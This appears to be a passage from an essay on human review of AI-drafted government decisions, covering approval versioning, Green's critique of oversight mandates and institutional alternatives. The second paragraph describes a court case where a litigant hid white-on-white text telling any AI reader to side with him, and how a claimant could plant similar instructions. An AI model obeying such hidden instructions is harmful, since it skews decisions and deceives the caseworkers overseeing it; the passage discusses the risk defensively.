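If the lawyer's account is right, better training against automation bias would not have helped, because he had noticed the errors but nothing tied his approval to the document his side eventually filed. Hopkins recommends attaching each approval to a specific version, so that any later change is visible. Filing software could enforce this by refusing any document that differs from the approved version.

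A document may also contain text that the model reads but the reviewer cannot see. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself hid tiny white text on a white background in his court filings. Most of it instructed any AI system reading the filings to agree with him. The Connecticut court was not using AI to decide the matter, so the hidden text had no effect. In an office that does use AI, a claimant could hide similar instructions in a supporting letter, and a caseworker who read the letter on screen would not know why the model's draft was so favourable. The office could reduce this risk by showing the caseworker the plain text that the model received.

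### Whether required review makes flawed systems acceptable

In 2022, Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued from the evidence that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. He also argued that the policies do harm because they make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt, and because they let the agency and the company that sold the system blame the person who approved the decision when something goes wrong.

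Oregon's standard for reviewers, "If this is wrong, it's on me", may well make an employee read more carefully. But if the employee has two minutes per letter and no way of seeing bias, the standard assigns responsibility to someone who could not have prevented the fault. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

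Some experiments support the claim that a human reviewer makes people more willing to accept AI. In a 2021 study of care planning in Japan, Naomi Aoki found that people trusted an AI system more when they heard that humans remained involved in the decisions. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova reported in 2024 that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its output, although their adjustments tended to reduce its accuracy. Neither study shows that a government adopted a harmful system because a rule promised review. That part of Green's argument is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence from actual purchasing decisions.

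Defenders of review can reply that the experiments mostly test people in poor conditions, with little time, experience or feedback. The EDPS accepts much of the criticism and lists several common but wrong assumptions, including that human operators know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions. It proposes improving the conditions, for example by giving reviewers stable, healthy and fair work. The gain of 7.6 points in the traffic-light trial suggests that better design can help, but does not show that the problem is solved.

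Green's proposal partly answers this reply. He would shift the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and the public could examine its case. An office with good evidence about its reviewers could therefore still rely on them. Palmer, in *The red flag for AI?*, likewise argues that authority, competence and independence should belong to the oversight system as a whole instead of to a human checkpoint in every decision. Palmer also argues that people should have clear ways to contest a decision and have it corrected quickly.

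Institutional approval can fail, just as a tired caseworker can sign a bad letter. Officials who want a system can produce a favourable evaluation of it, and a model may change several times in the year after its approval. Even a well-tested system will sometimes wrongly refuse someone. If that happened to Ms Dunn, she would need someone with the time and authority to reopen her file.
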